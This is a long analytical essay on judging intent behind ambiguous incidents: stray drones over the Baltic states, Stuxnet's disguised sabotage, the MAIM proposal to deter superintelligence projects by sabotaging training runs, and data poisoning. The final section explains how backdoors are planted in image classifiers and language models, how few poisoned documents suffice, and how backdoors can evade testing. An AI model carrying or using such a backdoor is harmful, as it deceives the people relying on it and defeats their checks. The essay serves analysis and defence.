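Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, went further than Herem. After drones hit Latvia in May, he said that Russian electronic warfare was "deliberately diverting" Ukrainian drones from their targets in Russia (quoted in Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). This could mean that Russia pushes the drones away from its ports without caring where they go, or that it chooses Latvia as their destination.

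Militarnyi's *Russian Electronic Warfare Units in Kaliningrad Are Redirecting Ukrainian Drones* cites a report in the British newspaper The Telegraph that Russian units are jamming and spoofing drones to send them toward the Baltic states and Finland. However, *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, published by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, calls claims of systematic takeover and redirection "likely exaggerated" and finds navigation errors caused by disruption more plausible in most cases. The Texas experiments support this view, since the researchers found it much easier to make a drone lose its way than to steer it precisely. But a spoofer who wants to embarrass Estonia doesn't need precision, because a crash anywhere in the country could be enough.

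Either way, the diversion is an induced failure. But if Russia wanted only to protect its ports, neither Russia nor the drone's owner intended the damage in Latvia. Both could truthfully call the damage an accident, even though Russia had interfered with the drone on purpose.

Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* argues that Russia violated the Baltic states' sovereignty under international law if its interference drove the drones across the border, whether or not it meant to. In the article's interpretation, an unlawful use of force must be "against" another state, so an unintended incursion would normally not qualify. It could qualify if Russia knew or should have known the likely consequences and neither took precautions nor issued warnings. After drones crashed in March, Russia would find it hard to claim that it did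 not know the risk in May.

This standard is easier to apply than a test of intent, because investigators can use earlier, public incidents to establish what a government knew. It is also uncomfortable for Ukraine, which knew by May that drones on these routes could end up in Latvia and kept flying them. Ukraine did, however, have the strong justification of defending itself against an invasion.

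### What the wreckage could show

According to Daily Baltic, Herem said that the surviving drone parts had provided no evidence against Ukraine's account. Kommersant's *Беспилотники ВСУ попали в воздушное пространство Эстонии 39 раз за 12 дней* (2026) reports a stronger version of his statement, that the debris makes it impossible to prove that Ukraine intended the routes.

If investigators had read the planned route from a drone's memory and found no leg through Estonia, their finding would strongly support Ukraine's account. If they had only an engine and some burned wing, they could not have found evidence of a planned route, so the lack of such evidence would not support that account. The reports do not make clear which parts survived. Estonia also has no confirmed explanation for a drone that entered near Krabi on November 11 after crossing Lithuania and Latvia.

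Wreckage may not identify a drone's owner. After NATO or Latvian forces shot down a drone over eastern Latvia in June, the Latvian military soon called off the search for its remains. The interception took place at a fairly high altitude, which could have scattered the fragments widely, and the military had no information on the drone's country of origin, according to LA.LV's *Fragmenti, iespējams, izkaisīti plašā apvidū*. Air defenses thus destroy some of the evidence that would show whether the intruder was hostile. They also leave their own debris, which can be mistaken for the intruder's. Meduza found that a photograph from Poland, circulated as an image of a downed Russian missile, showed a NATO air-to-air missile.

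### The depot at Rēzekne

On May 7, 2026, three drones entered Latvia from Russia. At least one hit an oil depot in Rēzekne, 40 kilometers from the border. According to Just Security, one drone hit the depot, one crashed in a field and one flew back out of Latvia. European Pravda's *How the Ukrainian drone incident brought down Latvia's government* (2026) reports that two drones hit the depot. The tanks were empty and nobody was hurt. Ukraine acknowledged that the drones were its own, apologized and offered help.

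Nobody in the Latvian government accused Ukraine of an attack, but the incident still led to the government's fall. Prime Minister Evika Siliņa forced out the defense minister, Andris Sprūds, because Latvia's drone defenses had not reacted quickly enough. Sprūds's party then left the coalition, which other disputes had already strained, and Siliņa resigned on May 14. A military review later found some shortcomings but led to no disciplinary penalties, and its report is classified, according to LA.LV's *Pārbaude par dronu incidentiem, kas “gāza valdību”, noslēgusies*. A government that accepts an incident was an accident can evidently still suffer politically, because voters can ask why it failed to stop the drone.

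The Rēzekne incident is also the only one in either set where AI may have played a part. A Gerbera is a decoy that relies on simple satellite navigation, and nothing in the accounts of the Polish incursion suggests that any drone chose its own target. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' center for autonomous systems, said that Ukraine's long-range drones contain "early forms of artificial intelligence" and search for targets programmed into them. Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* reports that Kairišs thought a drone might have struck the tanks in Rēzekne because they looked like tanks in Russia. Latvian officials had no confirmation of this.

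If Kairišs is right, Russian interference sent the drone to the wrong country, where its software found something that matched its target. Without that software, the drone would probably have come down somewhere unimportant instead of hitting an oil depot, the kind of site a deliberate attacker would choose. Target recognition can therefore make a stray drone's behavior look more deliberate, and the better the software works, the weaker the choice of target is as evidence of intent.

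### Shooting first and asking afterwards

After Rēzekne, governments became more willing to shoot down drones. On May 19 a Romanian F-16 on NATO's air policing mission destroyed a drone over Estonia, the first such interception there. According to WTOP's *The Baltic flank is now a live escalation zone*, Estonia's defense minister at the time, Hanno Pevkur, said it was "most likely" a Ukrainian drone that jamming had diverted, and contacted Ukraine's defense minister immediately afterwards. Estonia did not need to determine intent before the jet fired, because an armed drone can kill people whatever its owner intended.

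On September 1, Estonia tracked around a dozen drones near its border during a Ukrainian attack on western Russia. One headed for the city of Narva, and Estonia, with only the drone's course to judge by, activated its ground-based air defenses and warned the public. The drone then turned back toward Russia without crossing the border. About half an hour later, a different drone entered southeastern Estonia (Myronyshena, 2026, *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*).

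On the night of November 10-11, all three Baltic states issued alerts, including one for Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 people. Finland briefly restricted air and sea traffic in the eastern Gulf of Finland. Lithuania's prime minister said four drones had been detected across the region, according to Reuters' *Baltic Nations, Finland Issue Drone Warnings Amid Russia-Ukraine Strikes* (2026). Euronews' *'A restless and difficult night' in the Baltics* (2026) reports that NATO jets tried twice to shoot one down over Lithuania and failed. Debris from a NATO missile was later found on the ground.

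### Russia's version

Moscow accuses Ukraine of using NATO airspace as cover (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations briefly issue drone alerts as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). Russia's envoy to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, Dmitry Polyansky, has said that Estonia provides its airspace for Ukrainian attacks, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti (Nikolaev, 2026, *Украинские дроны почти 40 раз нарушали воздушное пространство Эстонии*). Russia's foreign intelligence service has claimed that Ukraine intends to strike from Latvia (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2026, *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states*). All three Baltic governments deny letting Ukraine use their airspace for attacks, and Latvia has formally demanded a retraction.

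Ukraine would gain something from such a route, because Russia could not shoot at drones over Estonia without attacking a NATO member. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung calls the accusation implausible because the Baltic states would need the alliance's consent. This argument is not very strong, since a government can quietly ignore the flights without asking anyone. Herem's figures are better evidence against the accusation. If there were a secret corridor, a large share of the drones should have used it and stayed in Estonian airspace for as long as possible, but the known entries were few and mostly brief. A government that had agreed to the flights would also have had little reason to let a Romanian jet shoot one of the drones down.

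### The same behavior, read differently

Both sets of incidents involved military drones that crossed a border during an attack on another country, in an area full of electronic interference. Officials drew opposite conclusions largely because of what they knew about the sender.

| | Russian drones in Poland, 2025 | Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states and Finland, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the sender could gain | Knowledge of NATO's reactions, and pressure on Ukraine's supporters | Safer routes to Russian ports |
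| What the sender could lose | Little, if NATO did not retaliate | Support from some of its closest allies |
| Communication | A warning from Belarus, none known from Russia | Direct contact between defense ministers |
| Conduct afterwards | Denial | Admission, apologies and offers of help |
| Main official reading | Deliberate, say Poland and Germany; NATO's commander initially reserved judgment | Unintended |

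Observers can reasonably take a sender's interests into account. Suppose the physical evidence is three times as likely if the sender chose the route than if the drones strayed. An observer who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Russia chose the route should raise that estimate to 75%. If the drones were Ukrainian and the same observer started at 2%, the estimate should rise to about 6%. The numbers are illustrative, but a person can treat identical evidence consistently in this way and still conclude that Russia probably chose the route and Ukraine probably did not.

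A state's conduct after an incursion deserves less weight than it seems to have received. Ukraine needs Baltic support, so it would apologize whether a drone had strayed or a commander had knowingly taken a shortcut through Estonia. Russia would probably deny wrongdoing in either case. An apology is good for relations and may make future cooperation easier, but it is weak evidence about who chose the route. Ukraine could give its allies better evidence by showing them the routes it had loaded into the drones, although it could alter those files. The Baltic states are already discussing with Ukraine how to reduce the incursions, and a lasting fall in their number would matter more than another apology. The incursions had not stopped by late November.

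European officials' judgments also show signs of bias. Several dismissed jamming as an explanation when Belarus offered it in 2025, but readily accepted it from Ukraine six months later. The later incidents should have made them somewhat less sure about the earlier one. Estonia's 39 entries fell on just 12 days, an average of more than three a day, which shows that strays can arrive in groups. The drone near Krabi crossed two countries first, apparently without a mission in either, which weakens the argument that only a programmed mission takes a drone deep into foreign airspace. Neither fact shows that Russia's drones entered Poland by accident, since 19 violations in one night is still far above Estonia's average and some of the drones in Poland probably flew farther.

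Some official statements were more about blame than intent. In March, Baltic and Finnish authorities said that the incursions resulted from Moscow's war whether the drones were Russian or Ukrainian, according to Meduza's *Last week, Ukrainian drones reportedly landed in Latvia, Estonia, and Lithuania* (2026). That view is defensible, but no flight data could change it, and a government that uses it to explain a particular crash is no longer trying to find out what happened.

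Sydorenko urges readers to treat the Polish incursion as part of a pattern that includes later Russian flights into Estonia, Romania and Denmark. This reasoning is sound when the other incidents are clear on their own. For example, three crewed Russian fighters spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace that September, and trained pilots are less likely than decoy drones to get lost. The reasoning becomes circular if analysts use the pattern to judge each ambiguous drone incursion deliberate, then count that incursion as further proof of the pattern.

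Russia now applies the same reasoning to Estonia. It believes Estonia is hostile, so it sees Ukrainian drones over Estonian territory as proof of collusion, and it believes Estonia's denials no more than Poland believed Russia's. At the end of November, Russia's foreign ministry said that Russia would take Estonia's "hostile actions" into account in its military planning.

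## Stuxnet and sabotage made to look like malfunction

When Ukrainian drones strayed over the Baltic states, officials immediately suspected electronic interference because Russia was known to be jamming the area. Sabotage works better if the victim never suspects it. Stuxnet, a malicious program that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz from about 2007 to 2010, damaged machines in ways that engineers could mistake for ordinary breakdowns. Stuxnet contained no AI, but it is the best-documented case of sabotage disguised as malfunction, and a 2025 proposal would use similar sabotage to stop states from racing to build the most powerful AI.

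### How the centrifuges broke

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas in a rotor at very high speed. At Natanz, Iran connected its centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades. The IR-1 centrifuge it used was an obsolete European design that never ran reliably. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that Iran tolerated constant breakage because it could build centrifuges faster than they failed. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, a protection system closed the valves around it so the rest of the cascade could keep running. The isolated centrifuge appeared on operators' screens as a grey dot among green ones. Grey dots were so common that they appear in official press photographs from 2008.

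Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, reconstructed two attacks from the code and from pictures of the plant. The first attack turned the protection system against the centrifuges:

1. The program waited for a rare combination of conditions in the plant, then recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings.
2. It replayed those readings in a loop, so that operators and automatic alarms would notice nothing unusual.
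3. It closed valves so that gas could enter the cascade but not leave, and apparently falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors so that the relief valves stayed shut.
4. It stopped before the rising pressure could wreck the whole cascade.

The pressure strained the rotors so that they would break early, though not necessarily during the attack. An engineer who later examined a cracked rotor would have found nothing unusual in the records from when it was strained. The attackers also limited the damage. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), the program closed valves in only six of a module's 18 cascades, which could have damaged many centrifuges without arousing the operator's suspicion.

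In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler method. The new version raised the rotors' speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up, taking them through speeds at which they vibrate and can crack. It suspended the plant's normal control program, which then stopped updating the speed in its memory, so any screen that drew on that memory would have kept showing the last normal value. This version did not replay old readings, although many accounts of Stuxnet say it did. Langner points out that staff in the hall could have heard the change in speed if they had taken off their ear protection.

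Iran's engineers had good reasons to blame the centrifuge failures on bad parts or poor workmanship. The IR-1 centrifuges had always broken down often, the engineers' instruments showed normal operation, and Stuxnet stressed the rotors in two different ways, which made a common cause harder to see. Even an engineer who suspected sabotage might have looked for tampered equipment instead of malware, because earlier saboteurs had supplied the Iranian program with doctored equipment.

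### How much damage it did

Iran has never published a count of the centrifuges it lost, so estimates rely on international inspectors' records of how many were installed. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the number peaked at 8,692 in November 2009 and that Iran had disconnected about 1,000 of them by February 2010. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* (December 2010), the Institute for Science and International Security argued that Stuxnet could explain the loss, because the breakage was higher than expected even for the IR-1 centrifuge. Wired (2011) noted that a manufacturing defect was also possible. Langner says nobody outside the plant knows how many of its controllers Stuxnet infected.

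The institute later estimated that routine operation had broken another 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Iran Times. If both figures are right, a broken centrifuge picked at random was as likely to have failed in routine operation as because of Stuxnet. The evidence of sabotage was the number that failed within a few months, which an engineer could not see by examining one rotor.

The effect on Iran's nuclear program is also disputed. Langner estimates a two-year setback. But Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer (2025) note in *Sand in the gears*, a study of sabotage in world politics, that Iran's total production of enriched uranium rose during the attack. Both can be true if the program would otherwise have grown faster, which is hard to test. Because Iran had thousands of spare centrifuges, Langner doubts that destroying every working machine at once would have delayed the program longer.

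### Discovery and attribution

Stuxnet was discovered through its behavior on ordinary computers. The 2009 version copied itself through USB sticks and trusted networks, using previously unknown flaws in Windows and stolen security certificates. Contractors who worked at Natanz carried it to their other clients, and it eventually infected roughly 100,000 computers worldwide. In 2010 a little-known Belarusian antivirus company, VirusBlokAda, found it and alerted the rest of the industry. An earlier version had been in a public malware database since 2007, but no antivirus company had understood what it was for.

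Investigators could tell that Stuxnet was deliberate before they knew who had made it, whereas in most of the incidents in the earlier sections they knew who owned the weapon but not what the owner intended. The program searched for one particular arrangement of centrifuges and hid what it did to them, which no accident could explain. Langner argues that its developers must have tested it on working centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, which criminals or terrorists would not have been able to do.

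The case against particular governments rests largely on leaks. On June 1, 2012, David Sanger of the New York Times reported that the United States and Israel had developed Stuxnet together, in a secret operation begun under President George W. Bush and continued under President Obama. Sanger's sources were mostly unnamed officials, and neither government has formally admitted responsibility. Officials who want credit for a success are not fully reliable sources, as Iran's boasts about the captured American drone showed, but their account of Stuxnet fits code that independent experts have examined.

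### North Korea's failed missile tests

Outsiders have no comparable evidence about North Korea's missiles. In March 2017 the New York Times reported that Obama had ordered the Pentagon three years earlier to step up cyber and electronic attacks on the missile program, hoping to make test launches fail in their first seconds. By the usual count, North Korea launched its Musudan missile eight times in 2016, with one success. Either sabotage or haste could explain this record, since North Korea had never flown the Musudan before that year.

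North Korea's successful missile tests in 2017 did not show whether sabotage or bad design had caused its earlier failures. It had turned to new missiles with a different engine, and several flew well, including its first intercontinental ones. The new engine could have fixed a bad design, but it might also have avoided sabotage tailored to the old one. Kim Jong Un had reportedly ordered an investigation into whether the United States was interfering with the launches. If he did, the suspicion of sabotage took up his officials' time whether or not any sabotage had worked.

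### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a deterrence system based on the threat of sabotage. The paper calls this system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

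Hendrycks and colleagues start from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it might be able to dominate every rival, and a state that lost control of it might endanger everyone. Rivals would see either as a threat to their survival, so they would try to stop the project before it succeeded. They think rivals could do this, because the largest data centers are easy to find and very hard to protect. Burying one deep underground would add years and enormous costs, and would still leave it open to hackers and disloyal insiders. A government that expected rivals to disable its project would have little reason to race. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this situation already exists, and that states should make it safer by agreeing on what would provoke sabotage and by letting rivals inspect their data centers.

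They arrange the possible actions on a ladder. The last column of the table, added here, describes how the victim might see each step.

| Step | Examples | What the victim might conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages | Nothing, if the spying stays hidden |
| Covert sabotage | Degrading a training run, making chips fail more often | That the system has a fault |
| Overt cyberattack | Disrupting cooling or power, deleting code | That someone attacked, though perhaps not who |
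| Physical attack | Striking a data center or its power plant | That a state attacked, and probably which one |
| Broader hostilities | Striking many data centers or threatening other assets | That a wider conflict has begun |

Covert sabotage is the step that Hendrycks and colleagues compare to Stuxnet. Insiders might corrupt a model's training data, or hackers might quietly interfere with training so that the finished model performs poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, "providing cover to many cyberattacks." But they also want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates needlessly. These aims conflict, because a victim that mistakes an attack for a bug has misread it.

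### The criticisms and the replies

Several critics doubt that states could agree on what they were deterring. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly calls for an attack. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that rivals would struggle to observe each other's progress. Wildeford and Delaney also question whether a threat of sabotage is believable, since the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

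Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They propose drawing a fairly definite line at a large fleet of AIs that develops the next generation of AI without human involvement. They expect such a fleet to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to react. They add that vague threats can also deter, and that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. The last point is fair, but it doesn't show that sabotage would make the race less dangerous.

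Other critics doubt that sabotage would achieve enough. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that it would delay a project without stopping it. Developers monitor training closely, so they might notice interference early and return to a saved copy of the model. Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), argues, as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage can still be useful if it pushes a determined rival toward less risky methods or makes it spend heavily on protection.

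In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely the whole argument is to hold if the United States leads and China responds. The estimate combines a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The product is about 25%. The inputs are personal judgments, but the calculation shows how the argument can fail even if each step is more likely than not.

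### Can sabotage deter if it passes for a fault?

Wildeford and Delaney give difficult attribution as one reason MAIM would not work like nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't need attribution. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, so a state must know who attacked it, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of disabling the AI project itself. A government that expects to lose its project has a reason not to start it, whoever the saboteur might be.

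This is a good answer for a victim that recognizes sabotage but cannot name the saboteur, but it is weaker when the victim sees only a fault. If a training run fails and the developer blames a software bug, it will look for the bug and try again. It may lose months, as Iran may have, without learning that a rival objects. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state can learn from early, limited attacks that it has crossed a line. For that to happen, the state has to recognize the attacks. Rovner and colleagues make a similar point about sabotage in general, that saboteurs who want to deter should let the victim work out who they are, even if they deny it in public.

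A state could make its ability to sabotage widely known while keeping each operation secret. Rivals might then hesitate to start a project even if they never identified a particular attack. But they could also mistake an ordinary bug for sabotage meant as a warning, and retaliate.

Abandoning covert sabotage would not remove the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Two of the RAND critics have since suggested relying less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience, and Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also emphasizes resilience. If a system can absorb sabotage, rivals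 have less reason to attempt it and the owner has less reason to panic over a fault.

### When every fault looks suspicious

The discovery of Stuxnet changed how people interpreted trouble at Natanz. Before the discovery, inspectors found that Iran had disconnected centrifuges in 11 cascades, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program* suggested that those cascades might have had significant problems. In November 2010, a few months after the discovery, enrichment stopped for up to a week, and the institute's *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (2010) speculated that Stuxnet might be responsible. Both interpretations were reasonable given what the institute knew at the time. But the November stoppage could also have resulted from an ordinary fault, or Iran might have halted the machines to clean its computers.

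The size of this effect depends on how common a saboteur's victim thinks sabotage is. Suppose that one in five large training runs disappoints for ordinary reasons, and that sabotage always makes a run disappoint. A developer who starts with a 2% suspicion of sabotage should raise it to about 9% after a bad result. If the developer knows that a rival practices sabotage, and so starts at 30%, the same result should raise the suspicion to about 68%. The developer would be reasoning correctly in both cases, even if the rival had done nothing.

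Governments are not always careful about alleging sabotage. Rovner and colleagues recount that after a train derailment killed 151 people in India in 2016, the prime minister spoke of a conspiracy directed from Pakistan. Forensic reports later ruled out explosives as the cause of the broken track, and investigators filed no charges. Such accusations appeal to officials because they draw attention away from poor maintenance.

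A saboteur may not need to carry out an attack. Delaney notes that China could falsely claim to have planted backdoors in American models, which might stop the United States from trusting the models for sensitive work. A military that could not rule out such a claim would have to treat a later malfunction as possible confirmation of it.

Sabotage made to look like malfunction makes accidents between rivals harder to settle. If an American drone hits a Chinese ship, China has to decide whether the United States intended it. Once both countries are known to sabotage each other's systems, the United States also has to decide whether China caused the malfunction. China could not easily prove that it didn't, because a successful covert operation would also leave little evidence.

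States that know they may be sabotaged also have a reason to hide their faults. Inspectors' reports from Natanz let anyone, presumably including the attackers, estimate how many centrifuges had failed. In *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack*, Warrick describes how United Nations officials watched on surveillance cameras as Iran removed more than a tenth of the plant's machines and brought in replacements. Details of the causes would have been even more useful to the attackers. Wired reported that information about the centrifuges' breakage, and the speeds at which it occurred, "would have been gold" to a saboteur. If Iran had announced that it was replacing a batch of faulty rotors, the attackers would have learned that it had mistaken their sabotage for a malfunction.

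A frank report of an accident carries a similar risk, because rivals could learn from it which faults to imitate. Iran's arrangement with the inspectors avoided part of this problem, because they counted its centrifuges but Iran did not have to explain why it had disconnected any. Rivals could likewise agree to report only the time, place and type of system involved, and only for incidents the other side was likely to notice anyway. Such a notice would give a saboteur little new information. It would also do little to convince the other side that the incident was an accident, because most of the evidence for that is in the technical details the notice leaves out.

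## Data poisoning and faults that cannot be traced

Stuxnet was a computer program, so analysts who obtained a copy could work out what it did. A trained AI model instead relies on weights, numerical settings acquired in training that cannot be read as instructions. A saboteur can change those weights without access to the model by tampering with its training data, which is called data poisoning. If someone had poisoned the training data for the patrol boat in the first section, the boat's owner might find the fault as hard to explain as the frigate's government would.

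No one has publicly confirmed a case of data poisoning on a battlefield. A memorandum from INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, lists prominent real-world cases, none involving a weapon: a Microsoft chatbot; Wikipedia and a public image collection; a network of propaganda websites; and a study of doses of the drug warfarin. Armed forces still worry about poisoning. A US Army software official named Swanson warned in Breaking Defense (2024) that an adversary might target the military's own training data. The best evidence on poisoning comes from experiments and mathematical proofs. In the experiments, researchers usually planted the poison themselves, so unlike a real investigator, they already knew the right answer.

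### How bad data changes a model

Imagine that the patrol boat's software sorts vessels into classes, including coast guard cutters and missile boats. Engineers train it in roughly this way:

1. They collect many images of vessels and label each with its class.
2. The model guesses the class of an image.
3. A training program compares the guess with the label and adjusts the weights slightly, so that the next guess will be closer to the label.
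4. The program repeats this many times over the whole collection.

The training program treats every label as correct. If someone labels cutters as missile boats, it adjusts the weights toward that mistake.

A saboteur who mislabels images throughout the training collection makes the model worse at everything. Testers will probably notice, because they check the model on images they kept out of training. To plant a backdoor, the saboteur instead adds some images of cutters with an unusual mark on the deck and mislabels only those as missile boats. The model still learns to tell ordinary cutters from missile boats, but also that the mark means "missile boat." It passes its tests because no test image contains the mark.

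Backdoors don't always need wrong labels or artificial marks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers that occur naturally, such as a red car somewhere in the picture. Such a trigger can appear by chance, so a backdoor could activate at a time the attacker did not choose. The report also describes attackers who alter the weights directly or build the backdoor into the model's structure instead of poisoning the data, so clean training images don't prove that a model has no backdoor.

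Someone can also fool a sound model with misleading input, for example by painting a cutter with a pattern that the software misreads. This resembles camouflage, and the GPS spoofing described earlier works on the same principle. This kind of attacker has to influence what the sensors receive while the model is in use, whereas a poisoner may have finished years earlier.

| Interference | What the attacker changes | Result of ordinary tests | Where evidence might remain |
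| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General poisoning | Training data | Lower accuracy | Training data |
| Backdoor through poisoning | Training data | Normal accuracy | Training data, weights, the input that set it off |
| Backdoor planted by the trainer | Weights, structure or the training process | Normal accuracy | Weights, training records, the input that set it off |
| Misleading input | The scene or the sensor signal | Normal accuracy | Sensor recordings, objects at the scene |

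### The same mistake without a saboteur

If the boat takes a cutter for a missile boat, there are many innocent explanations:

- An annotator confused two similar hulls, or a software error attached the wrong label to a batch of images.
- The collection contained too few cutters.
- The boat was operating in waters or weather unlike those in its training images.
- Engineers tuned the model until it did well in one test area, which made it worse elsewhere.
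- The model learned a shortcut. If most of the cutters in its training images were in harbor, it may take a cutter on the open sea for something else.
- The rival repainted or refitted its cutters after the training ended.
- A sensor was faulty.
- The model was simply wrong this time, as even a 99% accurate classifier is once in a hundred images.

In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) describe how a targeting model trained in forests might misidentify vehicles in a desert. A model could fail even in an environment its training data covered, if engineers had tested and tuned it only in Europe. The researchers warn that such failures can be hard to detect.

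Shortcuts are the most difficult of these causes for investigators. Reese and colleagues call the resulting vulnerabilities "natural Trojans." A model trained only on images of cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognize cows, and an attacker can exploit that reliance as if it were a planted trigger. Finding a pattern that reliably makes the boat misidentify cutters therefore does not show that anyone planted the weakness.

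### How little poison it takes

In October 2025 a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found that an attacker could poison language models of every size they tried with about 250 documents (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Earlier researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text.

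The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and randomly distributed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. They increased the amount of clean text in proportion to model size. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller models and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

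The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish, a harmless behavior, whenever it saw a trigger phrase. Each document contained some ordinary text, then the phrase, then gibberish. The team chose this behavior because they could measure it without further training. They measured how much adding the trigger to a prompt increased the text's perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable it is. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every size of model, but with 100 the attack failed.

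For the largest model, the 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, there were about 155 million of them. An inspector who read 10,000 documents at random would then have had less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one. An automatic filter could easily find gibberish, but would have more trouble with poison written to look like ordinary text.

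The experiment has important limits for military purposes. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant complex ones, such as writing insecure code. Nobody knows whether the pattern holds for much larger models. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since shown that a backdoor can survive such training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and that tests on clean inputs do not reveal it.

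The figure of 250 also should not be applied to a vessel classifier, which learns from labeled images rather than text from the web. Anthropic points out that an attacker's main difficulty was always getting any poisoned data into the training set. That should be harder with a navy's own images than with public websites, unless the attacker has someone inside the navy or one of its contractors. But if a similarly small number of images is enough, one dishonest employee could insert them.

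### A backdoor that no test can find

Testing the finished model may not help. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that under standard cryptographic assumptions a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. "Efficient" means that the test's running time does not explode as the model grows. They define an undetectable backdoor by comparing how often a test flags backdoored models with how often it flags honestly trained ones. For every efficient test,

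*| chance of flagging a backdoored model − chance of flagging an honest model | ≤ a negligible amount*

The result of such a test is almost equally likely whether the fault was an accident or an attack, so by Bayes' rule it barely changes an investigator's odds.

They proved two versions. One works for any model, but assumes that the investigator can only feed the model inputs and look at its outputs. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The trainer adds a signature checker to the model and lets the checker control the output whenever an input contains a valid signature. The attacker can then slightly alter any image so that it carries a valid signature. Without the key, finding an input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible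 to solve. However, an investigator who could look inside the model might notice the checker.

In the other version, the investigator can see everything, including the weights and the training data. The trainer uses the correct data and procedure but rigs the random numbers with which training begins, hiding a pattern in them that lets the attacker flip the model's answer. Detecting the pattern would require solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same kind of problem being hard.

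This stronger version applies only to simple networks with one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer sets at random and does not adjust. Engineers normally train every layer of a modern image classifier, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive that. They call the construction a proof of concept. Their attacker also controls the training, as a contractor might. They think an outsider who only poisons the data would probably not be able to make a backdoor this hard to detect.

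Their theorem covers only tests of the finished model, so a buyer could still supervise the training, perhaps by supplying the random numbers and requiring a mathematical proof that the trainer used them. This would take considerably more computing power than ordinary training. An attack may also reveal the backdoor. In the version with rigged random numbers, someone who has seen one doctored input can trigger the backdoor on any other input. A navy that had kept the exact image on which its boat fired might therefore learn more from it than from any test before the incident.

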